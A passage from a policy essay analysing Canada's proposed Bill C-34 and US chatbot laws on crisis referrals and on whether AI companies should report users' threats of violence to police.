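Section 51 covers users who express suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm themselves, or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The AI service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The crisis service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human. The company does not need the user's name for this, only a rough idea of where they are. A model could make the referral even inside an encrypted chat.

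The bill's wording may cause problems because suicidal thoughts range from a passing wish not to wake up to a plan for tonight, and an immediate interruption suits some better than others. The bill does not require the service to end the chat, so a model could presumably make the referral and continue the conversation. A suitable referral may also be hard to find for a user who is about to hurt someone else, because most crisis lines focus on suicide and distress.

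Section 12 does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, but they cannot respond to a suicidal message unless software examines what users write. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that this means scrutinising vast numbers of lawful conversations, which could deter people from discussing crime or mental health. It also suggests the crisis services might include the RCMP. That reading seems strained, because section 51 directs the user to a service and does not send the conversation anywhere. The objection to scanning is stronger, although software can check a message without storing it or showing it to a person.

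The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* presents the exclusion of private messaging as a privacy protection. That exclusion applies to social media and other online services but not to chatbots, so the bill would cover Dana's conversation.

The bill deals with police notification in two other sections. Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it. The guidelines cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is potentially much lower than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", though the Commission could narrow it. The guidelines do not cover users who are a danger only to themselves.

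Section 58 requires each operator to give the Commission a digital safety plan containing:

- its criteria and processes, "if any", for deciding whether to notify the police
- how many times it notified them
- which agencies it notified
- the circumstances of each notification

The company must also publish the plan, but without the circumstances, and it may leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information. A company with no criteria can comply by saying so. Even so, a published plan would normally show which agencies had received the company's referrals. OpenAI did not name the agencies when it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals.

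The guidelines would not be binding. But if a company didn't follow them and failed to report someone who went on to kill, the victims' lawyers would probably use the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The guidelines could therefore still change companies' behaviour.

By 5 December 2026 the bill had reached the House of Commons heritage committee. One day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The bill must also pass the Senate.

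Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP who told the House that the government estimated the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue guidance. Guidelines on notifying the RCMP are therefore unlikely before 2028.

Canada may also legislate separately. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

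### Chatbot laws already in force

California and New York already require crisis protocols for AI companions, meaning chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Both laws cover suicide and self-harm but not threats to others.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's AI companion law | Canada's Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force since November 2025 | In committee |
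| What the protocol covers | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The same, plus an intention to seriously harm others |
| What the service must do | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Interrupt and direct the user to a service where a human is available |
| Duty to notify police | No | No | No, but guidelines on when to do so |
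| Duty to identify users | No | No | No |

None of the three requires a service to find out who its users are. California's extra protections for minors apply when the operator knows a user is a minor. From July 2027, operators there must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without information that identifies users. Bill C-34 could lead to age checks on a chatbot if its operator has reason to suspect it gives access to pornography, but proving one's age need not reveal one's name.

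New York's law may not cover some anonymous users. It defines an AI companion partly as a system that retains information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones. A logged-out chat may not meet that definition if the service retains nothing from it, though the user may be in just as much danger.

All three could help Dana find a crisis line, but none would send anyone to Dana's home. A legislature that wanted help sent in person would have to decide whether companies should collect location data from every user in case a few need an ambulance.

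### Proposals for reporting threats to others

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue that companies should not decide alone which threats the public hears about. A potential victim cannot see the conversation and has no other way to learn of the danger. Van Dort adds that under current US law companies have to choose between their customers' privacy and public safety without clear guidelines. Her expert tipline would relieve them of some of these decisions, and she argues that it would keep the police away from cases that don't need them.

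The weakness of this proposal is the number of reports it could require. Van Dort suggests that companies could have to report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat. In the earlier invented example, that would mean reports about 1.2 million harmless users a week. Requiring human review first would reduce the number to about 12,000, but each report could still contain a private conversation and whatever identifying data the company held. If the law punished missed reports but not needless ones, companies would have a strong incentive to report too many users.

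Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes mandatory reporting for a related reason. He argues in *Everything All At Once* that it would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He prefers making companies disclose their reporting policies, and credits the government with resisting pressure to go further after Tumbler Ridge. Bill C-34 provides for a review after five years of whether reporting should become mandatory.

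His argument is persuasive against a broad duty to warn, but less so when a reviewer has already read an explicit threat against a named person. By then the company has intruded on the user's privacy, so keeping quiet protects little of it and leaves the victim in danger. Disclosing OpenAI's policy would not on its own have protected the woman in the Florida case if that policy had been never to report anyone.

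Another approach is to keep reporting voluntary but protect companies that report in good faith. Many US states have done something similar for therapists. In California, therapists can limit their liability by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and by notifying the local police, according to *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*. An AI company that knows it has such protection can decide based on the evidence, rather than on whether it is more afraid of being sued for reporting or for not reporting.

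However, protection from lawsuits gives companies less reason to avoid careless reports. A law could limit this protection to reports where a trained person has reviewed the case and the police have received enough of the conversation to understand it, including the model's replies. It should also treat a report as adequate even if the company cannot name the user. Otherwise, companies might start collecting names just to qualify.

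Bill C-34 comes closest to a policy of published thresholds, but independent audits would strengthen it considerably. An auditor could sample cases that reviewers decided not to report, remove the users' names and ask outside experts whether they agree with the decisions. This would reveal mistakes that a list of criteria cannot. People planning violence might use the published criteria to avoid detection, so companies should publish the general rules but not the exact phrases or scores that lead to a flag.

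In CP24's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026), one advocate says the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on how the details are worked out. The Commission's guidelines will be among the most important details, because the bill gives no examples of what should lead to a call to the RCMP.

Some people would prefer that companies never report private chats. Their best argument is that people use chatbots to think aloud, as they might use a diary, and nearly all who write about violence will never hurt anyone. If they know that nobody will report them, they can say what is wrong and perhaps be talked out of violence. Edwards's study, if it is right, suggests that deterring such conversations can lead to deaths. But an absolute rule would also forbid a company to report a threat when its staff had already read the target's name and the planned date, and few people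 would accept that if they were the target.

A limited duty would avoid most of these problems. Once a trained reviewer has confirmed a serious threat against an identifiable person, the company would have to tell the police, using whatever data it already holds. It would not have to scan conversations, identify users or report people who are a danger only to themselves. Such a law would have covered the Florida case, which OpenAI reported anyway, but perhaps not Tumbler Ridge. Its main effect would therefore be on companies that do not report voluntarily, and nobody knows how many threats those companies see.

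Any duty to warn that depends on what a company knows gives the company a reason to know less. It could dismiss its reviewers or encrypt its chats, and it would then have nothing to report. Lawmakers could make companies disclose whether people review flagged conversations, so the public would at least know if a company stopped. Lawmakers could also require human review, but that would rule out encrypted services.
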